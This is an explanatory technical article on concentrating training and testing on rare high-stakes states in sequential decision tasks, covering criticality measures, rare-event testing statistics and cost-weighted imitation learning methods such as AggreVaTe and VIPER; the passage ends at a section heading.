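# Weighting training and evaluation toward rare high-stakes states in sequential decision tasks

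## What is a high-stakes state, and why do ordinary training and testing neglect it?

In a sequential decision task, an agent acts many times in a row, and each action affects the situation it faces next. Examples include driving a car, playing a video game, steering a robot arm, and working through a long programming job with a language model. In many of these tasks, a few moments largely determine the outcome. Ordinary machine learning gives every moment equal weight, so nearly all training data and test time go to moments where little is at stake. Researchers in robotics, automated driving, and language-model safety have developed ways to shift training and testing toward the few high-stakes moments.

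### Basic terms

A *state* is the situation an agent is in when it must choose an *action*. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions. A *rollout*, or episode, is one complete run through a task. At each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well or badly that step went. A *cost* is a negative reward.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is its Q-value minus the average value of the state under the policy. An action with an advantage of zero is as good as the policy's average action in that state.

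Policies learn in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more probable. In imitation learning, the policy learns from a record of another agent's actions, often a human's. The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to copy the recorded actions and gives every recorded step equal weight.

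### Rarity, importance, danger and failure

In most states, the choice of action matters little. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of an automated car on an empty highway, which can speed up, slow down or drift slightly to one side without affecting how the trip ends. If a car in front slams on its brakes, however, the automated car has to slow down. They call a state *critical* when the choice of action greatly changes the expected outcome. (Their formula for the Q-value differs slightly from the definition above because it assumes the best action at every later step.) When they showed people six positions from Pong, the participants agreed that only two were critical, both with the ball almost at the paddle.

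A *high-stakes state* is a critical state in which the worst available action is very harmful or irreversible. Missing the ball in Pong, by contrast, only loses a point. The safety literature is mostly about high-stakes states. They are easy to confuse with three other things.

A rare state is one that the agent seldom visits. A delivery robot may pass a street market once in a thousand runs, but this rarity is harmless if every sensible action there works out fine. A critical state can also be common. A robot that crosses a tramline on every trip has plenty of data about tramlines, so ordinary training has a fair chance of teaching it to cross them safely.

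A state can be dangerous without being critical if nothing the agent does can change the outcome. On 15 January 2026 a delivery robot stalled on railway tracks in Miami, and a train destroyed it about 15 minutes later. Its operator, Coco Robotics, blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). If the fault left the robot unable to move, its state was not critical, because the robot could not have prevented the collision. A person nearby might have been able to, so whether a state is critical depends on whose actions are being considered.

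A critical state is also different from the failure itself. A crash comes after the critical state, and most visits to a critical state end without one. For this reason, Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warn against collecting only crashes as training data. A policy also needs near misses, so that it can compare the actions that led to a crash with those that avoided one. They add that much of a recorded crash may be uninformative, because the run looks like any other until another vehicle does something threatening.

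### A delivery robot at a rail crossing

For example, suppose a delivery robot makes runs of 100 steps. One run in 1,000 includes a rail crossing, a single step at which the robot must wait or go. The penalty for a wrong action is 1 at any ordinary step and 1,000,000 at the crossing. The robot has a 1% chance of error at every step, and for simplicity, a mistake does not alter the rest of the run.

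In 1,000 runs the robot takes 100,000 steps, one of them at a crossing. The expected loss from ordinary steps is 100 × 0.01 × 1, or about 1 point per run. The expected loss from the crossing is 1/1,000 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10 points per run. So one step in 100,000 accounts for about 10 of the 11 points of expected loss.

The advantages are also much larger in magnitude at the crossing. The right action has an advantage of 0.01 at an ordinary step and 10,000 at the crossing, while the wrong action has an advantage of −0.99 at an ordinary step and −990,000 at the crossing.

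Behavioural cloning takes no account of this difference. A developer who records a million steps gets about ten crossings, and those ten carry a hundred-thousandth of the total weight in training. The usual score for such a policy, the share of steps on which it picks the right action, has the same blind spot:

| Policy | Correct steps | Expected loss per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot as described | 99% | 11 |
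| Half as many errors at ordinary steps | 99.5% | 10.5 |
| Half as many errors at the crossing | 99.000005% | 6 |
| Always wrong at the crossing | 98.999% | 1,001 |

Anyone choosing between these policies by accuracy would pick the one in the second row. They would also see almost nothing wrong with the policy in the fourth row, which drives the robot in front of every train.

The example is simplified, but robots do make this sort of mistake. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The driver of an approaching bus braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were injured (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026). The operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the misreading of the signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined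 up (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). If that explanation is right, the example is too generous in assuming that the robot is as reliable at the crossing as anywhere else. Errors can cluster at particular junctions under particular conditions, and a robot with little practice at crossings may well do worse there than its average.

### How many clean runs are enough?

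Testing the robot on ordinary runs does not help much either. It fails at the crossing in one run in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1%). If a tester averages the loss over 1,000 runs, there is about a 99% chance that the sample contains no crash and the average is near 1. Otherwise, the average is near 1,001. The true average is 11, but the tester will almost never get a figure close to it.

A long record without failures does put an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3, so after n clean runs the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to Hanley and give it for n above 30. They were warning surgeons,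 some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death, that such a record does not make the risk zero.

Bounding the delivery robot's failure rate at one in 100,000 runs takes 300,000 runs without a crash, or 30 million steps. But a robot whose true failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have an even chance, it would have to be more than four times safer than the standard requires.

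The same arithmetic applies to automated cars on a larger scale. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test-driving could establish that such cars are safe, given how rarely human drivers crash relative to the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. The 3/n rule gives the same figure.

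That distance is now within reach. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But RAND's figure requires that no deaths occur over the full distance. It also assumes that the driving policy never changes, so a developer who retrains the software partway through is, strictly speaking, testing a new driver and has to restart the count.

### The curse of rarity

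Collecting more data is a slow way to solve the training problem, even though a developer who records ten times as many runs gets ten times as many crossings. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to the *curse of rarity*, in which the events of interest are so improbable, among so many variables, that most of the available data contain very little information about them. They prefer this term to the popular "long tail" because they consider the exact shape of the probability distribution irrelevant to the problem.

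Liu and Feng's argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which to adjust a network's parameters to improve its objective. Training repeatedly estimates the gradient by averaging the contributions of a batch of samples. They divide the data into normal and critical events and assume that the contributions of normal events average out to zero. In a finite batch, however, these contributions do not cancel exactly, and the remainder adds noise to the estimate. Replacing every normal contribution with zero therefore reduces the estimate's variance without changing its expected value.

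The size of the reduction depends on a further assumption, that the squared size of a sample's contribution has nothing to do with whether the sample is critical. Write ρ for the share of critical events in the data. Then

variance using all data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using critical data only.

If one step in 100,000 is critical, the ordinary estimate has at least 100,000 times the variance of the filtered one. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the ordinary estimate needs at least 100,000 times as many samples to be equally precise.

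Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm (one event in 100,000 has rarity 5), so the variance grows only in proportion to 1/ρ. This also assumes, as they state, that the variance of the filtered estimate does not shrink as the events become rarer. If the contributions of individual samples stay the same size, it does shrink, and the ordinary estimate gets no noisier. The problem is then that the signal weakens while the noise stays the same. Describing the problem as a fall in the signal-to-noise ratio, as the 2022 version of the argument does, seems safer.

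The theorem fits the delivery robot only roughly. The robot can learn from ordinary steps until it has mastered them, so their contributions do not average out to zero early in training. In reinforcement learning, the contributions are also far from equal in size, because a mistake at the crossing weighs a million times as much as any other. The noise there comes mostly from the crashes themselves, since only about one in a hundred batches of 1,000 runs contains a crash, and that batch far outweighs the rest. Liu and Feng say that neither of the theorem's assumptions has to hold strictly in practice. That is reasonable for the general conclusion, but it makes the factor of 1/ρ more an illustration than a prediction.

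The theorem does not change the fact that filtering produces no new crossings. Discarding the ordinary steps makes the existing crossings easier to learn from, but someone still has to find or stage any new ones.

These problems get harder as the robot improves. If its error rate at the crossing falls from 1% to 0.1%, the developer sees a tenth as many failures to learn from, and the tester needs 3 million clean runs instead of 300,000. Standard methods for unbalanced data cannot handle imbalance this severe. According to Liu and Feng, the imbalance in safety-critical perception for automated vehicles is often more than a million to one, whereas existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one.

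They discuss three approaches to the problem. One is to concentrate on rare events. Another is to improve generalisation. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, typically without having a serious crash, so a learner with enough general understanding may not need many examples. The third is to make critical events less frequent, for instance with roadside sensors that detect what the car cannot.

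### Changing what the policy learns, and changing what the tester sees

Concentrating on high-stakes states follows different rules in training and evaluation. In training, it changes the policy. The developer of the delivery robot might give each crossing step more weight or fill the training data with crossings. The developer doesn't need to correct for this distortion afterwards, as long as the robot still handles ordinary streets well enough.

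In testing, the policy stays the same and only the selection of cases changes. The 300,000 clean runs in the earlier calculation contain about 300 crossings. A tester who stages 300 crossings directly and sees no error can put the error rate at crossings below 1%. Since one run in 1,000 includes a crossing, multiplying by that frequency gives the same bound as before, one crash in 100,000 runs. This takes 300 decisions, compared with 30 million steps in ordinary testing. Without the multiplication, the tester would overstate the risk a thousandfold. Importance sampling makes this correction case by case, drawing test cases from a distribution where failures are more common and reweighting the results.

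The shortcut works only if the tester knows how often crossings occur and is right that the serious harm happens there. If a developer concentrates training on the wrong states, the robot will be no better in the right ones, but a sound test can still catch that. When the tester makes the same mistake and stages the wrong states, the result is a clean record and a false bound.

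## How is the importance of a decision measured?

Concentrating training or testing on high-stakes states requires a way to find them. This was easy at the delivery robot's crossing because there were only two actions and the penalties were known. Most agents have many more actions, and their developers have to estimate the penalty for each one. A *criticality measure* assigns a state a number for how much the choice of action matters there. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen such measures, which sometimes rank the same two states differently.

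### Scores built from Q-values

The simplest score is the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used I(s) to ration advice. A trained teacher agent watches a student agent learn to play Pac-Man or drive an underpowered car up a hill, and may suggest an action only a fixed number of times. It gives advice only in states where I(s) passes a threshold. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who computed it from the student's own partly learned Q-values and treated it as a sign of the student's confidence. They use the teacher's fully learned Q-values instead, so I(s) better reflects the importance of the state itself. As *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out, the formula pessimistically assumes that the student will take the worst action,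 so it represents the risk in the state.

Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average one instead:

max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) × Σ Q(s, a),

where |A| is the number of actions. This is the expected loss from acting at random once rather than acting well.

A third option is the variance of the Q-values across actions. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a score proportional to this variance, with the Q-values defined for optimal play after the action. A human trainer supplied the score, much as a driving instructor might tell a student to watch out without saying which manoeuvre to make. Because people often don't know the optimal policy, Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, removed it from the definition and asked only for a number between 0 and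 1 that reflects the spread of the Q-values.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derive the variance from a more basic idea. Before the agent acts, its total reward R is uncertain partly because it has not chosen yet and partly because of whatever happens later. The importance of the choice is the amount of uncertainty that choosing removes:

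Var(R | s) − average over a of Var(R | s, a) = Var over a of Q(s, a).

One approach scores states by giving every action equal probability, and calls the top 10% of states critical. In a maze with a wall of cliffs and a single gap, the score peaks at the gap. In the game Breakout, the score drops once the paddle is certain to meet the ball, even before the ball arrives.

### Two states that the scores rank differently

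All three scores rise and fall together when there are only two actions, but they can conflict when there are more. Suppose an agent has four actions. In a "trapdoor" state, three actions are fine and one is terrible, with Q-values of 10, 10, 10 and −90. In a "tightrope" state, one action is fine and the others are fairly bad, with Q-values of 10, −30, −30 and −30.

| Measure | Trapdoor | Tightrope |
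| --- | --- | --- |
| Best minus worst | 100 | 40 |
| Best minus average | 25 | 30 |
| Variance | 1,875 | 300 |
| Gap in action probabilities (explained below) | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Best minus worst depends only on the size of the worst mistake, so the trapdoor scores higher. Best minus average measures the average loss from a random action, so the tightrope scores higher. In the trapdoor state, a random action loses 100 points one time in four, or 25 on average. On the tightrope, it loses 40 points three times in four, or 30 on average. The trapdoor scores higher on variance because variance squares each deviation, and the single bad action accounts for three quarters of the total.

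Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, compare two states with 21 actions each. In the first, the policy's choice earns a reward of 100 and every other action earns −100. In the second, the rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100. Abandoning the policy's choice lowers the reward by 200 in the first state, while a random action lowers it by 100 on average in the second. Yet the rewards in the second state have about twice the variance (3,667 against 1,814), so variance would rank that state as more important. The difference between the best and worst rewards is 200 in both states, so it can't distinguish them.

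The right ranking depends on the mistakes one expects. The tightrope is more dangerous for a clumsy beginner, but the trapdoor is more dangerous for an agent under attack, because the attacker will pick the worst action.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues studied an attacker who subtly alters what a game-playing agent sees so that it takes its least preferred action. They decide when to attack by subtracting the agent's lowest action probability from its highest. If the agent has Q-values instead of probabilities, they convert the Q-values with a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action.

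The last row of the table uses T = 1. The trapdoor scores 0.33 because its three good actions share the probability, so an attacker following this rule would prefer the tightrope, where it can do less damage. At T = 1,000 the order reverses, with the trapdoor at about 0.024 and the tightrope at about 0.010. The score also can't exceed 1, so a sure loss of 40 points and a sure loss of a million get nearly the same score. Grushin and colleagues instead use the difference in log probabilities. For a softmax policy, this equals best minus worst, divided by T, so it reflects the size of the loss.

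Variance, by contrast, gives high-stakes states too much weight because it grows with the square of the stakes. At the delivery robot's crossing, where a mistake does a million times as much harm as elsewhere, the variance is a trillion times as large. The square root of the variance is probably a better training weight.

### Several mistakes in a row

An agent can often recover from one bad action but not from ten. Grushin and colleagues therefore define what they call *true criticality* over a run of n actions:

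c(t, n) = expected reward under the policy − expected reward if the agent acts at random for n steps from time t and then returns to the policy.

Later rewards count for less, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by γ. The random actions may include the one the policy would have chosen.

Grushin and colleagues estimate the score by simulation because there are |A|ⁿ possible sequences of n random actions, too many to try. They run the agent to time t, save the simulator's state, and let the policy continue to get a baseline. Then they repeatedly return to the saved state, insert n random actions, and average the drop in reward, adding trials until the average is precise enough. They stop each trial after h steps, which leaves out roughly γ^h of the effect. With γ = 0.99, stopping after 459 steps leaves out about 1%. Collecting the data for two Atari games, with two agents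 each, took about a week on one machine.

The resulting measure of importance is in the task's own units, such as points lost, so a user can interpret it. When n = 1 and the policy takes the best action, it equals the value of the best action minus the average value across actions.

Grushin and colleagues compare the agent's policy with random actions, although comparing it with the worst action would give a more cautious figure. They argue that the action an agent rates worst may not actually be bad, in which case the score would be too low. Their own score has a similar weakness, because it is too low where the agent's policy is bad. If the delivery robot always drives in front of the train, it loses 1,000,000 at the crossing, while a random choice between waiting and going loses 500,000 on average. The true criticality of the crossing is then −500,000, which would put it at the bottom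 of a list of states to inspect. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a definition that avoids it.

### Who acts afterwards?

Q-values depend on the policy that acts afterwards, so changing that policy can change which states are critical. Suppose a robot drifts towards a kerb, and falling off incurs a 100-point penalty. The average penalty from drifting is 1 point if the policy corrects the drift 99 times in 100, but 100 points if it never does.

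Skill can also make a state more critical. In Spielberg and Azaria's example, a basketball player's decision whether to attempt a three-point shot matters more for a professional than for a novice, who will probably miss.

If criticality is measured assuming optimal play after the decision, it depends only on the task. Grushin and colleagues object that this requires finding an optimal or near-optimal policy, which may be intractable. The assumption also understates the danger of a mistake that an optimal player could recover from but the real agent can't. Measuring criticality under the agent's current policy avoids both problems, but the list of critical states goes out of date whenever the developer retrains the agent.

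Q-values are also averages, so they don't reflect risk. Suppose one action always earns 0 and another wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability. Both have a Q-value of 0, so the choice would count as unimportant under every score so far. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), which concerns agents that act over many turns, uses a stricter definition, under which a state is routine only if every action the policy might take leads to the same probability distribution of total reward. Any other state is critical, including the one in this example.

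### The straight-road problem

A sudden turn of the wheel could send a car into a wall even on a straight, empty highway, so the worst available action is disastrous even in a state that seemed clearly not critical. Spielberg and Azaria raise this as a difficulty for the whole idea of criticality. If the empty road is critical, then almost every moment of driving is, and there are no particular states to concentrate on.

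On an empty road, where most actions do no harm, the variance in outcomes across actions depends on the penalty for a crash. If one action in 100 causes a crash and the penalty is 100 points, the variance is 99. If the penalty is a million points, the variance is about 10 billion. With a realistic crash penalty, the empty road therefore scores very high on this measure of importance.

The proposed solution weights each action by the probability that the agent will take it. If a policy takes the bad action at the trapdoor once in 10,000 visits, the weighted variance there is about 1, compared with 1,875 when all actions count equally. The weighted measure seems closer to what people mean by a critical moment, because people rarely worry that a competent driver will suddenly swerve into a wall.

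Weighting the variance by the agent's own action probabilities can hide dangerous states. A robot that always drives in front of the train has a weighted variance of zero at the crossing, because it only ever takes one action there, so the crossing counts as unimportant. The definition in *Drowning in Routine* has the same consequence. Weighting by plausibility works if the agent's usual actions are known to be sound, but a safety test is run to find out whether they are.

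Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, restrict the size of the mistake instead. Their measure, SCRIM, is for robots that learn from demonstrations. Written so that higher Q-values are better, it is

C(s) = Q(s, a*) − min Q(s, a* + δ), with each component of δ no larger than a limit ε,

where a* is the demonstrator's action and δ is a small nudge to it. By this measure a slight drift on an empty road scores near zero, while the same drift beside a lorry scores high.

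One method of estimating a decision's importance freezes a trained policy and trains a second network to make small changes to the policy's actions, rewarding that network when the task fails. A third network learns how much each change raises the chance of failure. The changes continue at every later step, so the resulting Q-values apply to a robot that keeps making small errors.

In a task where a robot arm picks up a hammer, SCRIM peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. A slight misalignment at this point will make the robot drop the hammer. Variance and best-minus-average scores peak during contact instead. Ciftci and colleagues suggest this is because those scores reflect sensitivity to arbitrary actions, including ones the robot would never take, and require accurate Q-values for all of them.

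They also used each score to weight the steps in behavioural cloning, then ran the resulting policies 100 times on each of four simulated tasks. The average success rates were:

| Weighting | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 48.5% |
| Best minus average | 46.0% |
| Variance | 49.2% |
| SCRIM | 61.5% |

With this many runs, the differences between the first three rows are within the noise. SCRIM's lead exceeds the noise, although SCRIM brought no gain on peg insertion, one of the four tasks.

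A limit on the size of mistakes is only meaningful when mistakes can vary in size. A choice between waiting and going allows no small deviations, so the limit would not apply to the delivery robot that entered a Tallinn crossing on a red light. The developer also has to judge where to set the limit. On a scale from −1 to 1, Ciftci and colleagues set it at 0.2 for the hammer task and 0.005 for the other three.

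### Sampling actions from a language model

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query or a command. Researchers sample actions from the model itself rather than averaging over all possible strings, because most strings are gibberish.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, did this with agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each state they drew alternative actions, finished each run by always taking the model's most probable next word, and computed the standard deviation of the final reward. Across 294 states from 70 questions, more than half had almost no effect on the outcome, and about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. (The maximum is 0.5 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.)

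Finishing each run in a fixed way keeps later randomness out of the score, but it captures only one possible future per action. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead hold one action fixed, let the rest of the interaction play out several times, and then repeat this for other actions. This *nested sampling* splits the variance of the reward into a part due to the action and a part due to later events, as in Karino and colleagues' derivation.

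In one task, a model receives a request before the tool it needs is available, so it should hold off. In one group of runs, the model declined correctly every time, but the reward varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. A method that selects states with mixed results would have picked this state for training, although the model had nothing to learn from the recorded actions.

Chen and colleagues also require headroom, meaning that some action must do better than a reference policy does on average. Among the states that meet this requirement, they choose the one where the action explains the most variance. For Gemma, this was the turn after the missing tool arrived (0.0267, against 0.0103 for the turn before). When the user had left out information instead, it was the turn before the information arrived (0.0361, against 0.0000 for the turn after). For another model, Nemotron,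 they trained the earlier turn even in the missing-tool task. The state most worth training can therefore differ between models on the same task.

### Confidence is not the same as stakes

Another way to avoid Q-values is to measure how spread out the policy's action probabilities are. The usual measure is *entropy*, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action in that state and highest when all actions are equally likely.

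Huang and colleagues also define a critical state as one where the policy's choice of action has low entropy. This definition only makes sense for a policy trained to act as randomly as possible without losing much reward. Such a policy acts randomly where the choice of action matters little, so low entropy suggests that the choice matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that is nearly deterministic in every state, which would make every state critical. Even with training that rewards randomness, they found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if the simulator cuts off extreme actions at a limit, a policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing what happens.

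Shen and colleagues instead treat high entropy as a sign of criticality. They reason that an agent hesitates when several options look plausible and the choice is hard. In their data, highly critical states did have higher entropy. *DiVeR* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It samples several candidate actions and measures how far apart they are in the model's internal representation. This distance correlates with a criticality score based on complete runs.

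Both approaches can work because, for a particular kind of policy, confidence is linked to stakes. Entropy alone doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. With two actions and a 1% error rate, the delivery robot's policy has an entropy of 0.056 both at the crossing and everywhere else, even though the stakes differ.

The link between entropy and criticality also follows partly from how Shen and colleagues define their criticality score. The score is a spread over the actions that the model would sample, so it is zero whenever the model always samples the same action, whatever the stakes. High entropy is a reasonable guide to where a model can learn from its own attempts, but selecting states by entropy will miss catastrophic mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

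### Finding critical states in video

Sometimes a developer has only video recordings, with no Q-values and no record of the agent's actions. For this case, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) train two networks in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*. A predictor watches a video of a run and estimates the total reward. A detector then gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1, which fades out the less important frames.

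Three objectives shape the detector:

- The predictor must still get the reward right from the frames that the detector keeps.
- The weights must be small overall, or the detector could simply keep everything.
- The predictor must do badly on the frames that the detector discards, which stops the detector from dropping important ones to save weight.

In a grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball, the detector's choices matched human labels with an F1 score of 80%. F1 combines recall, the share of critical states the detector found, with precision, the share of its choices that were right. With only the first objective, the score was 69%. The detector's weights also varied with context, averaging 81% for frames around the opening of an ordinary door when the agent had the key and 67% when it didn't.

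However, a frame that predicts the outcome may not be one where the agent had a choice. The frames just after a door opens are good evidence that the run will succeed, and the method scores them highly along with the frames just before. In a driving video, the most predictive frame might well be the crash itself, when it is too late to act. The method is better for narrowing down a long recording than for locating the exact decision. A detector trained on videos of a single policy also transferred poorly to other policies.

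### Choosing a measure

For training, the measure should reflect the mistakes the current policy is likely to make. SCRIM suits robots that learn from demonstrations and fail through small errors of movement. Nested sampling with a headroom check suits language-model agents, provided the model sometimes tries the better action. The scores depend on the current policy, but this does little harm in training because the developer can recompute them as the policy improves. If some mistakes are catastrophic, though, it seems wise to keep the states where they can occur in the training data, even after those states seem unimportant based on the policy's probabilities.

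A tester should avoid any score that comes from the policy under test. If a robot has wrongly learned that the crossing is harmless, its Q-values will reflect that error, and its confidence may still be high. The difference between the best and worst Q-values is a sensible starting point if they come from a separate source, such as a simulator or a better-trained agent. The straight-road problem then mostly means that the tester wastes some tests on easy situations. The tester can instead simulate random actions, as long as the baseline is the best known behaviour rather than the policy's own. If an exact model of the task exists, the tester can also rank states using model checking, which computes the probability of failure directly from the model.

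An agent that calls for human help needs a score it can compute as it acts. That score should reflect both how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be, because high stakes alone are a poor trigger. In the Pong study by Huang and colleagues, almost half of the participants who had seen the policy handle critical positions correctly still chose to take over in similar ones. Torrey and Taylor describe a better rule, in which the student announces its next action and the teacher steps in only if the state is important and the action is wrong.

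People also need time to react. Grushin and colleagues convert their scores into a *safety margin*, the number of consecutive random actions an agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a limit set by the user. Because true criticality takes too long to compute during a run, they estimate the margin from a quick score, such as best minus worst, using a table of past simulations. If a supervisor needs ten steps to take control, the alarm has to go off before the margin falls below ten.

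## How can imitation learning be weighted by the cost of a mistake?

Given N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, behavioural cloning trains a policy π by minimising the loss

L = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

To make some steps count more than others, a developer multiplies each step's term by a weight wᵢ:

L = −(1/N) × Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

Researchers use two kinds of weight. A *cost weight* measures how much worse an error in a given state would make the outcome. An *advantage weight* measures how much better a recorded action was than the demonstrator's average in the same state.

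Cost weights only affect which states the policy fits well when it can't fit them all. Given unlimited recordings and a policy flexible enough to fit them, cost weights would change nothing, because the best fit in each state would still be the demonstrator's own mix of actions. Advantage weights change the mix the policy learns, so it takes good actions more often than the demonstrator did.

### AggreVaTe: recording what each action costs

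A cloned policy that makes a mistake can reach states the expert never met, where it has no example to follow. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, addresses this by letting the policy act, recording what the expert would have done in each state it reaches, and retraining on all the data collected so far. But DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show why this is a problem with the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert would keep going straight, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore agree with the expert more often than one that stays on the road.

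Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, records costs instead of agreement. The *cost-to-go* of an action is the total future cost if the policy takes that action and the expert then takes over. It is the expert's Q-value with the sign reversed. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy up to a randomly chosen step. (In the first round, the expert does this part.)
2. Take an exploratory action, which may be random.
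3. Hand control to the expert for the rest of the run, and add up the costs.
4. After many such runs, pool the examples with those from earlier rounds and train a new policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

One simple way to train the policy is to fit a model that predicts the cost-to-go of every action and have the policy pick the action with the lowest prediction. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The loss contains no separate weight, but the effect is similar because the choice of action hardly affects the loss in states where all actions have about the same cost-to-go, and matters most in states where one action is ruinous.

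Ross and Bagnell prove that, with enough rounds and data, the learned policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T × ε, where T is the number of steps in a run. The term ε is the average extra cost-to-go per decision of the best policy the learner could represent, measured on the states met in training.

The guarantee is weak if the expert is far more skilled than any policy the learner can represent. Suppose a short route to the goal runs along a narrow road between cliffs, and a longer route is safe. The expert can drive the narrow road safely, so turning onto it has a low cost-to-go. The learner takes the turn and eventually falls off, even though it could have managed the longer route.

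AggreVaTe also has no mechanism for finding rare states. The delivery robot would contribute one example per run, taken at a random step, so only one example in 100,000 would come from a rail crossing. With random exploration, half of those crossing examples would involve driving in front of the train. Collecting them would therefore require a simulator, or an expert who can state the cost without a demonstration.

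### VIPER: resampling states by what an error would lose

Cost weights should help most when a policy is too simple to fit everything. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted policies that a computer could check for safety, which is very hard with neural networks. They instead trained decision trees, which choose an action by working through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. The tree imitates a neural network that already performs well and that also supplies Q-values. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats these steps:

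1. Run the current policy for several rollouts, using the network itself in the first round.
2. Label each visited state with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the pooled data, picking each state with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy.
4. Train a tree on this set with a standard algorithm.

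At the end, VIPER returns the tree that did best in cross-validation. If the network always picks the best action, the weight in step 3 is the gap between the best and worst Q-values. Resampling has the same average effect as putting the weight in the loss, and it lets the developer use tree-training software unchanged.

Bastani and colleagues also compare their theoretical guarantee with DAgger's. DAgger's bound multiplies the policy's error rate by the largest loss any error could cause, even if the policy never makes that error. Their own bound weights each error by how much it could lose in the state where it happens. In some tasks one error can forfeit all later reward, as when a robot lets a balanced pole fall. DAgger's bound then grows with the square of the run's length, while theirs grows only in proportion to the length, provided the policy is accurate in critical states. This guarantee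 applies only to a version of the algorithm with a convex loss. Decision trees don't have one, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

In one constructed example, a corridor task, a policy's accuracy in matching the teacher says almost nothing about its reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the one junction that leads to the reward, so it earns nothing. Always going right means disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere, but it leads to a different reward nearly as large as the one the teacher reaches.

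The main experiment used the Atari game Pong, with the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as inputs. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Smaller trees are quicker to check. Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action. This took under 3 seconds per state for the perfect VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree. For a neural network, a specialised tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

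In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node decision tree earned a perfect score. An automated proof tool still showed that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added one node to correct this and then proved that the tree never loses.

The teacher in that game had no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues used the logarithms of its action probabilities to compute the weights. Those weights reflect the teacher's confidence, which may or may not match how serious a mistake would be.

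*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but not the best possible for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the teacher well. This is the narrow-road problem again, and reweighting the states doesn't fix it.

The case for cost weights is less clear for neural networks, which are much more flexible. In the experiments by Ciftci and colleagues described earlier, only SCRIM did better than equal weights. Weighting by the gap between the best and average Q-values, or by the variance of the Q-values, did not.

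### Where the exponential in advantage weighting comes from

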